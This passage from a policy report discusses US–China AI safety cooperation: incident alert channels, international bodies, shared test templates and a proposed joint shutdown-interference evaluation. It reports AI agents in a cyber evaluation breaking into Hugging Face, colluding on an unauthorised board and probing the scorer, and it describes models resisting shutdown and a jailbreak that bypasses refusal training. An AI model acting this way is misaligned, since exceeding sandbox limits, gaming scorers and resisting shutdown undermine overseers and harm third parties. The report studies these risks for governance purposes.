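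China has the opposite problem. Its government has broad authority over technology companies, but it splits oversight among the CAC, the industry and science ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency) and other bodies. Some of these agencies lack technical skills, and many of the people who have them work in research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models or internal records. The government has so far sent CAC and NDRC officials to laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models.

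Lee and Hedlin are right about the missing duties, but governments would still learn about some incidents. Companies sometimes volunteer information, and American states have their own reporting laws. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious ones within an hour and most other network operators to do so within four hours. Those rules should cover an attack on a Chinese victim, but they do not clearly cover a Chinese developer whose agent has broken into a computer abroad, the case the other government would most want to know about.

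They therefore propose different remedies for the two countries. They want the United States to make testing of frontier models mandatory and to have an industry body or agency, rather than the company under audit, choose and pay the auditor. They suggest that in China the CAC could set reporting rules and technical bodies could develop and check the tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models from around the world. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how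 the evaluation's scorer worked.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's investigation both came out on 26 August. The US–China channel did not exist yet, but the dates show what it could have done.

| Date | What happened | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Little or nothing, as nobody had identified the attacker |
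| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Signs of the break-in, with the attacker still unknown |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | The likely cause, and that containment has begun |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and the safety group Redwood Research publish reports | A full account from which others can learn |

A warning would have been useful to Chinese developers from 16 July at the latest. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish weights on Hugging Face, so they had reason to replace their access keys and check that nobody had altered their files. But they could have learned this from Hugging Face's public disclosure. A government channel would have helped only if it had carried technical details that Hugging Face did not want to publish, or had delivered the warning a day or two sooner.

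The best time for an official alert was 20 or 21 July. Until then, an outsider who saw hundreds of coordinated programs attacking an American company might have suspected a government, and officials in Washington might well have suspected Beijing. An alert would have reached China more than five weeks before the full reports. It could have looked like this:

| Part of the alert | Possible wording on 21 July |
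|---|---|
| Time and target | 11–13 July, servers of Hugging Face |
| Event | AI agents in a developer's cyber evaluation broke into another company's systems |
| Cause | Probably the agents' own actions; no sign that a government directed them |
| Status | Containment began on 20 July |
| Confidence | Likely, with outside investigations to follow |
| Request | Check published weights against the original checksums, replace access keys, and report any related activity |

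The four days between disclosure and attribution would have been much more dangerous if the agents had attacked a power company in Guangdong. Chinese investigators would have traced the traffic to the United States, and American officials might have known nothing about it. The channel therefore has to let governments ask questions as well as send warnings. If Chinese officials could ask "Is this yours?", American officials could ask their AI companies that day, which might also lead OpenAI to check its agents sooner.

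No federal law would have required OpenAI to tell the US government in July. California's 15-day limit would have given the company until 4 August to report the incident, but only if it met the state's narrow definition, which is doubtful. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. If that covered a model still in internal testing, OpenAI should have reported to the EU's AI Office by 25 July. European officials could then have had a firmer right to the information than the US government, which was supposed to warn China.

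### CnAISDA and its limits

Foreign institutes looking for a Chinese partner often start with CnAISDA, which debuted at an event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It connects existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. It mainly represents Chinese AI safety work abroad and brings Chinese and foreign experts together.

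CnAISDA has no legal power to inspect a model, order a company to report an incident or commit the government to anything. The British and American institutes are not regulators either, and much of their access to unreleased models depends on companies' consent. But each is part of a government department, so its staff can take a worrying result directly to officials with more power, while CnAISDA's members would first have to find the right agency.

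| Task | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for severe risks | CAISI | AISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and others |
| Regulate public AI services | No single federal body | Existing regulators, each in its own field | CAC |
| Handle software flaws | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | National Cyber Security Centre | Industry ministry |
| Discuss AI safety with foreign experts | CAISI and the State Department | AISI | CnAISDA and the Foreign Ministry |

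A foreign institute could reasonably ask CnAISDA to find a laboratory to repeat a test of a Chinese model, or to compare how Chinese and British testers define deception. But it should not assume that the CAC will see an urgent alert sent there. China could solve this by naming one office to receive alerts and giving it authority to call on the others, without creating a copy of CAISI. Lee and Hedlin suggest that China consider a body with a broad mandate to review its oversight, as the United States did with the Super Intelligence Force.

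### The United Nations, China's proposed organisation and the summits

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a direct channel to the US or Chinese government. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies open to all of them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on risks and opportunities. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments that companies and other groups can also attend. The August 2025 resolution scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

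China has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. The proposal emphasised development and access to AI for poorer countries as well as governance, but didn't specify what role companies would have. A government considering joining should check whether China has since published a charter and whether members would have to accept common rules.

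Companies have their most visible role at the AI summits. At the first, in Britain in November 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a joint declaration. The second produced the Seoul commitments for developers. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025. The United States and China both endorsed the non-binding declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

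| Body | Who takes part | What it could do for interoperability |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Individual experts | Give governments a shared account of the evidence and common terms |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with companies and others | Let countries without frontier developers say what they need from reports |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Governments that join | Possibly support standards and training, depending on its charter |
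| AI summits | Governments and companies | Collect company pledges that others can check later |

None of these bodies is suited to issuing urgent alerts. A panel that reports once a year can explain why agents escape from test environments, but it can't warn a hospital that one has just escaped. It would help most by defining "AI incident" in a way that the US–China channel, the EU and other governments could all use.

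### Global rules and exclusive groups

In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, according to VOA. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations. The statements are consistent if he meant that each country should regulate its own companies. On that view, an incident channel is acceptable because it doesn't require any country to change its laws. The objection to global rules has some practical force, since an international body would probably be as slow as the standards committees. It is much less convincing against a common reporting form, because each government could still decide what to do with the reports.

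China objects mainly to groups that others design without it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods with the United States, but says that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also argues that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. By contrast, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States can bring other countries into an effective system.

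An alert channel between only the US and China leaves out other countries. The US–China agreement does nothing to help in a case like Australia's, where a model from OpenAI, an American company, got into a system belonging to a third country. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, has suggested extending the 2024 consensus on nuclear weapons first to other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and then to the UN. The incident channel could grow in a similar way if the US and China published their alert form and threshold after trying them out. Australia could then use the same form to ask the US government what had happened, without waiting for a treaty or joining a group.

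## Proposals for working directly with Chinese developers

Researchers, companies and customers abroad can also work with Chinese developers directly, without waiting for a treaty. A shared reporting template and a contact for reporting flaws would take the least effort and reveal very little. Testing one model from each country under the same conditions would produce better evidence but take more legal work. A Chinese company seems unlikely to get a seat in the main American industry body, because it now helps its members catch Chinese companies copying their models.

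Singer proposed in January 2025 that companies create "temporary scaffolding" until governments establish something permanent. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), written after the Shenzhen summit, argued that appealing to each side's self-interest may achieve more than a top-down accord.

### Expert meetings outside government

The best-known meetings of this kind are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises them. Participants talk in private and then publish a joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

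A company risks little by sending a safety specialist to such a meeting. It learns what foreign laboratories worry about, and it can influence definitions before anyone writes them into a standard. But most participants are academics, who can't promise that a company will change a test or delay a release.

Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI in October 2026 brought the talks closer to the developers. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted, according to Maxwell. The Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. Concordia knows the debate in Beijing well, but it can't speak for the government or DeepSeek's management.

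Organisers could make these meetings more useful by inviting the people who run each company's tests and giving them a small job, such as grading the same 50 logs from a shutdown test and comparing their verdicts. Meeting in Shanghai would avoid the reported travel limits on Chinese staff. If a series of meetings has produced only statements after a year or two, its funders should probably pay for joint tests instead.

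### Research topics that leak little

Joint research produces more than a statement, but some of it could help a rival build stronger models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks, which partners can turn into questions about any topic:

- Would the work make the world's most capable AI systems more capable?
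- Would it help the rival more than it helps us?
- Would it expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as a power grid?
- Would it let the rival plant a backdoor or misuse shared equipment?

They apply these to four areas of research.

| Area | Main danger | Safer version | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking a claim about a model or data centre | A partner hides a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Develop the method in public and pay people to find faults | Easier |
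| Protocols: agreed procedures and definitions | Companies or governments steer the text to suit themselves | Write down only what all sides already know | Easier |
| Infrastructure: shared software or computing power | A partner uses it to build stronger models, or tampers with it | Share general testing software | Harder |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Methods for drawing out a dangerous skill also improve it | Test for false or biased answers | Harder |

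The study compares risks but not benefits, and it doesn't advise against work in the harder areas. Some of its authors came from the Safe AI Forum, so they had a professional interest in finding topics that rivals can discuss, but their reasoning is easy to check.

Work on a "safety" topic can still be harmful, because it can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can make a chatbot both better behaved and more useful. To find the upper limit of a model's abilities, testers tell it to "think step by step", and some developers now build that instruction into their products because it improves the answers.

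The EU and American thresholds depend on training compute, so verifying it would be a good first project. A method that confirmed a company's total without revealing its code or data would help the EU's AI Office trust Chinese figures and Beijing trust American ones, and it wouldn't make anyone's model stronger. But the method would have to resist tampering, and researchers have only early designs.

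Sharing a safety device with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A reliable way to stop an AI model from copying itself might be just as safe to share, if the explanation didn't depend on how the model was built.

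*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) offers a longer list of topics. It came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) updated it after a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. Contributors included staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No contributor is listed as working for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which build some of the strongest open-weight models.

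The new edition groups its priorities by subject, such as cyber misuse and child safety, and doesn't rank them by how safe they are to share. But it identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers risk little by cooperating, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for sales. These include some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues are warier of evaluations, but the two positions are compatible, because partners can safely agree on what a test report should contain while keeping their best hacking tasks private.

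For open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues recommend filtering dangerous material out of training data, which they consider currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could bring that experience to a joint study. The partners could measure how far a model's score on hacking tests falls as they remove more hacking material from the data. They should keep the lists of removed texts private, because the lists would show attackers which material is most useful.

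Critics who worry about leaking sensitive information are right about tests of hacking and biological capabilities, and a confidentiality agreement wouldn't fix the problem. Choosing a topic where leakage is of little concern, such as a common definition of an AI incident, would avoid it.

China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Joint research offers Chinese companies a say in methods that foreign regulators may later adopt.

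### Evaluations that a company commissions or trades

DeepSeek and Tencent have both used outside evaluators. According to Thorbecke, Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of frontier risks in a system card. An outside evaluation gives a developer a report it can show foreign customers, and may reveal a fault before the developer's critics find it.

A reciprocal evaluation would put a model from each country through the same tests. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in summer 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and both published the results. A direct swap would be harder for an American and a Chinese company, because the American company would worry that the Chinese one might use the test logs for distillation, and each would see the other's test methods. A neutral evaluator could keep the logs and give each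 company only its own logs.

A company can undermine an evaluation by choosing a lenient evaluator, submitting an old model or delaying the report. Publishing results can also bring bad press. DeepSeek paid for a test and let Concordia publish the result, which led to headlines about its model resisting shutdown, while companies that published nothing avoided such coverage. If two rivals publish on the same day, neither faces bad press alone for being open.

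### Membership of an industry body

The Frontier Model Forum is an American non-profit that AI companies set up in 2023 to develop safety practices and share information. The Forum's *Membership* listed six members in June 2025, all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others may have joined since.

Chinese companies could probably meet the Frontier Model Forum's technical requirement for membership. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all models in wide use for at least 12 months. The best Chinese models trail the leading models by four to nine months, so most of these companies' flagships should qualify. Members must also publish guidelines for managing risks, show that a safety review can delay a release, support outside evaluation and help fund the Forum for at least three years. DeepSeek's new policy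 and its commission to Concordia would cover much of this on paper.

The larger obstacle is how members now use the Forum. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* (Hindustan Times, April 2026) reports that the three companies share information through it to detect distillation, especially by Chinese companies. If DeepSeek joined, it could hardly take part in discussions about whether it was copying other members' models. The Forum could keep that work separate, but its members would still have to trust that it stayed separate.

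Membership could also lend legitimacy to a rival. A Chinese company might use the Forum's name in its sales brochures while working for the army. The best safeguard would be to admit companies only on published evidence and suspend those that break their promises. But the Forum can check a safety framework much more easily than a secret military contract, so the objection still applies to any proposal that gives a company membership or use of the Forum's logo. It applies much less to test reports, which may embarrass the company.

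An informal link between the Forum and the Chinese industry alliance behind the December 2024 commitments would be easier. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, served on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus with Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Forum and the alliance could each publish guidance on the same subject, such as how to report a shutdown test, and compare the two texts in public.

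Some Chinese companies have joined American-based bodies that work in the open. Hsiao (2026), in *Cambricon takes a PyTorch Foundation board seat*, reports that the Chinese chip designer Cambricon joined the foundation in September, as did Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group. The foundation looks after PyTorch, free software for building AI models. The United States had put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022, so listed companies can still join some American-based bodies. This example may not apply to safety groups, because PyTorch's code is public and these groups often discuss flaws that nobody has fixed.

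The safety standards organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may soon matter more. It would operate without government oversight, and in September the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. If the new authority publishes its standards, Chinese developers could follow them without joining.

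Competition law worries all such groups. In September the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from American companies. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a report that the proposal is now part of the annual defence bill. The exemption might not protect what an American company tells a Chinese one.

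### One template for tests and weight releases

A common template would let readers compare system cards without requiring companies to run the same tests. Bengio and colleagues recommend that evaluation reports document the system version, the environment, the task, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk. With a few more fields, the same form could explain a decision to publish weights. Here is an invented example for one hacking test:

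| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Weights of 3 March, with their checksum |
| Environment | Simulated network, no internet access, no filters, 20 million tokens per attempt |
| Task | Take control of the main server |
| Methods for drawing out ability | Ten prompts, plus a copy retrained to stop refusing |
| Success | Full control within the token limit |
| Result | 2 of 40 attempts; 5 of 40 for the retrained copy |
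| Link to real risk | The network had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder |
| Reference model | The strongest open-weight model on 3 March, by name: 6 of 40 |
| Decision | Ethics committee approved the weights after four weeks of hosted use |

This form would take a few hours to complete if the company had already done the tests. The company could then reuse it in an EU model report, an American transparency report and a Chinese model card. DeepSeek could use it for the risk statements it has promised, without changing its policy.

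Companies sometimes sign pledges and then ignore them. By November 2025, eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the safety frameworks they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The template would make such failures easier to spot, because a blank field is easier to notice than a vague promise. Outsiders can also repeat some of the tests on open weights. A company could still run ten tests and report only the best three, so the template should include a list of every severe-risk test the company ran.

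Who publishes the template could matter in China. Singer observes that Beijing often launches its own version of an idea before joining an international one. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before endorsing the British summit's declaration. Chinese companies might therefore find it easier to adopt a Chinese template with matching fields than one with an American title.

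### A direct line for flaws and incidents

The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* identifies private-sector involvement as a missing part of the planned US–China channel. That gap matters because a government alert can't fix a model. Companies could partly fill it by publishing a contact address for security reports, an encryption key and a promise to reply within, say, two working days. Large Chinese technology companies already have teams that handle reports of software flaws. Those teams would also need to accept reports about model behaviour and have someone who can read them in English.

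Suppose a researcher in Toronto finds a prompt that makes Kimi K3.1 Pro ignore its refusal training. She sends Moonshot the version number, one example and a severity score, but leaves out her method for producing more such prompts. Moonshot can add a filter to its hosted model that day, but it can't add one to copies that other people run. The model's licence helps a little because large resellers need a separate agreement, so Moonshot should know whom to contact at each. Smaller users would have to rely on a public notice.

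A contact list needs to include cloud hosts and major customers as well as developers, because some incidents involve all three. Maxwell reports that in one recent breach, attackers used an access key exposed by the AI hosting company Fireworks to reach user data at Cursor, an American coding tool. They then sent a malicious version of an Anthropic extension to as many as 5,000 users. The weakness was at Fireworks, but all three companies had to respond.

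This proposal would fail if companies stopped replying, or if lawyers held back every message. Chinese rules on software flaws and American export controls both apply to some reports, so each company should decide in advance what it can send. Regular test messages would also help.

Developers can adopt some safety measures without waiting for governments, because they hold the logs and run the filters. Moonshot, for example, can block a prompt without an international agreement. The case for relying on governments is much stronger for a joint slowdown or a binding red line, because no company can make its competitors stop. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage.

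### Buyers, cloud hosts and regulators

Customers can require safety documents before doing business with a developer. A cloud company could require the completed template for every model it lists, whatever country the model comes from, and a ministry could ask for it in a tender. A Chinese developer that provided it would gain sales, which it may value more than praise from a foreign institute.

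Open weights weaken this pressure because users don't need the developer's permission to use the model. Global Times' *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* describes how Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, built an Arabic model by training MiniMax's M3 on more than a trillion additional tokens. That much training can change a model's safeguards, so even a perfect report on M3 wouldn't establish whether the Arabic version is safe. Humain could offer MiniMax its own test results in exchange for MiniMax's results on M3. But Alibaba's open models were downloaded over 3 billion times in six months, and most of their users will never negotiate with the developer.

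Buyers have the most influence when they want something besides the weights, such as technical support, early access or a reseller's licence. They also need to act together, or a developer can ignore the demanding ones. American buyers may prefer not to publicise their dealings with a Chinese developer, even about safety, because two Republican House committee members, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, have reportedly opened an investigation into companies that use Chinese AI.

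EU law puts firmer pressure on developers of models above the systemic-risk threshold. A Chinese developer could sign only the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, as xAI did, and get some of the benefits without accepting the copyright chapter. It might still decide that leaving the European market is cheaper than complying.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Legal difficulty | Information exposed | Dependence on government approval | Value if only some firms join |
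|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert meetings | Low for public material | Little | Some Chinese staff may need permission to travel | Moderate |
| Joint research | Low for publishable topics, high for hacking or biology | Depends on the topic | Usually low | High, since two teams are enough |
| Third-party evaluation | Moderate | Scores, settings and weaknesses | Low for public models, higher for unreleased ones | High for the models tested |
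| Industry membership | High | Unpublished methods and threat reports | High in practice | Low if most rivals stay out |
| Common template | Low | Scores and settings | Low | Moderate, and grows with each firm |
| Direct contacts | Moderate | Details of one flaw at a time | Usually low, but China's industry ministry must hear of software flaws | High, because each contact is useful alone |
| Buyers' conditions and EU compliance | Low for buyers, high for the EU | Whatever the buyer or regulator requires | Low for buyers, unclear for EU requests | High if large buyers take part |

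Companies could start on the template and the contact list immediately, because neither depends on a rival joining. A reciprocal evaluation should come next. It would use both and test whether companies from the two countries can carry out an agreement when the results might embarrass them.

### A pilot with one model from each country

The pilot needs an American developer and a Chinese one that isn't on the Entity List. Each would offer one hosted model that the public can already use. A university laboratory in Switzerland would be a reasonable evaluator. Singapore has more experience with multinational tests, but it signed the US-led San Francisco declaration in November 2026, and a laboratory inside the EU might worry a company that has yet to comply with the AI Act. The evaluator should have no recent income from either company and agree to take none for two years after the pilot.

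The pilot measures how often each model interferes with its own shutdown. This is a serious loss-of-control concern, but the results don't show anyone how to hack or make a weapon. The evaluator tests each model with and without its guardrails, and with and without an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Each model is run 500 times in each of these four conditions, for a total of 4,000 runs across the two models.

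How the evaluator divides the 500 runs matters, because repeats of one scenario tend to come out alike. If *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and *ρ* is how closely they resemble each other, from 0 to 1, then *n* runs contain about as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose *ρ* is 0.1. With 25 scenarios and 20 repeats, 500 runs are worth about 172, and the evaluator could tell a rate of 40% from one of 30% only just. With 100 scenarios and 5 repeats, they are worth about 357, and a gap of 7 points would be enough. The pilot therefore uses 100 scenarios.

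| Term | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
| Access | Both companies provide an interface with guardrails and one without, and freeze the model version during the runs |
| Confidentiality | The evaluator keeps the logs; each company may see only its own; neither sees the 80 secret scenarios |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes all results, good or bad, in English and Chinese, and marks every redaction with a reason |
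| Cost | A foundation with no stake in either company pays the evaluator; the companies provide free access |
| Stopping | The evaluator never stops early because of a score; it stops at once if an agent reaches a system outside the sandbox |

Model access would cost about $1,000, assuming 50,000 tokens per run, 200 million tokens in total, and an illustrative price of $5 per million. Staff would cost $156,000, for three people working 13 weeks at $4,000 a week each. If no foundation will pay, each company could put half the money in escrow before the tests start. But both companies would then be paying the evaluator, and both might hope for a lenient report.

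In the first six weeks, the evaluator writes the scenarios and the lawyers check the contract. The American company should ask the Commerce Department whether foreign staff may use the interface without guardrails. If they may not, the evaluator tests both models only with guardrails, to keep the comparison fair. The Chinese company doesn't have to export unpublished weights or users' data, but it would be wise to tell the CAC what it is doing. The evaluator then publishes the protocol, so nobody can change the rules after seeing a score.

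In week 7 the evaluator tries out the test on an open-weight reference model that both companies can download. It publishes 20 of the scenarios with the reference results, so each company can run them and check that the harness works. The main runs are in weeks 8 and 9, on computers with no internet access. If a developer updates its model during the runs, the evaluator discards that model's runs and starts again. If a model finds a real software flaw, the evaluator stops that scenario and tells the software's maker.

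In weeks 10 and 11, two people grade each run without knowing which company's model produced it. They also record whether the model's output refers to being in a test. The companies get the draft in week 12 and have seven days to correct factual errors or point out details that would help an attacker. The evaluator decides what to change. A company that withdraws after the runs begin can't block publication of the results collected before it withdrew.

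Suppose that without guardrails or the instruction, the American model interferes with shutdown in 8% of runs and the Chinese model in 34%. That 26-point gap is far larger than chance would explain. With the instruction, the rates fall to 1% and 3%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The Chinese developer could then add the instruction to its hosted model and recommend it to everyone who runs the weights. The American developer might do the same, since 8% is still 40 runs in 500.

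The partners should agree beforehand on what would count as failure. The pilot's measurements have failed if another laboratory runs the 20 public scenarios on the reference model and gets clearly different rates, and the cooperation has failed if either company tries to suppress the report. If neither happens, the companies could use the same contract for a second round with new models and a harder subject, such as whether a model deceives the people testing it.
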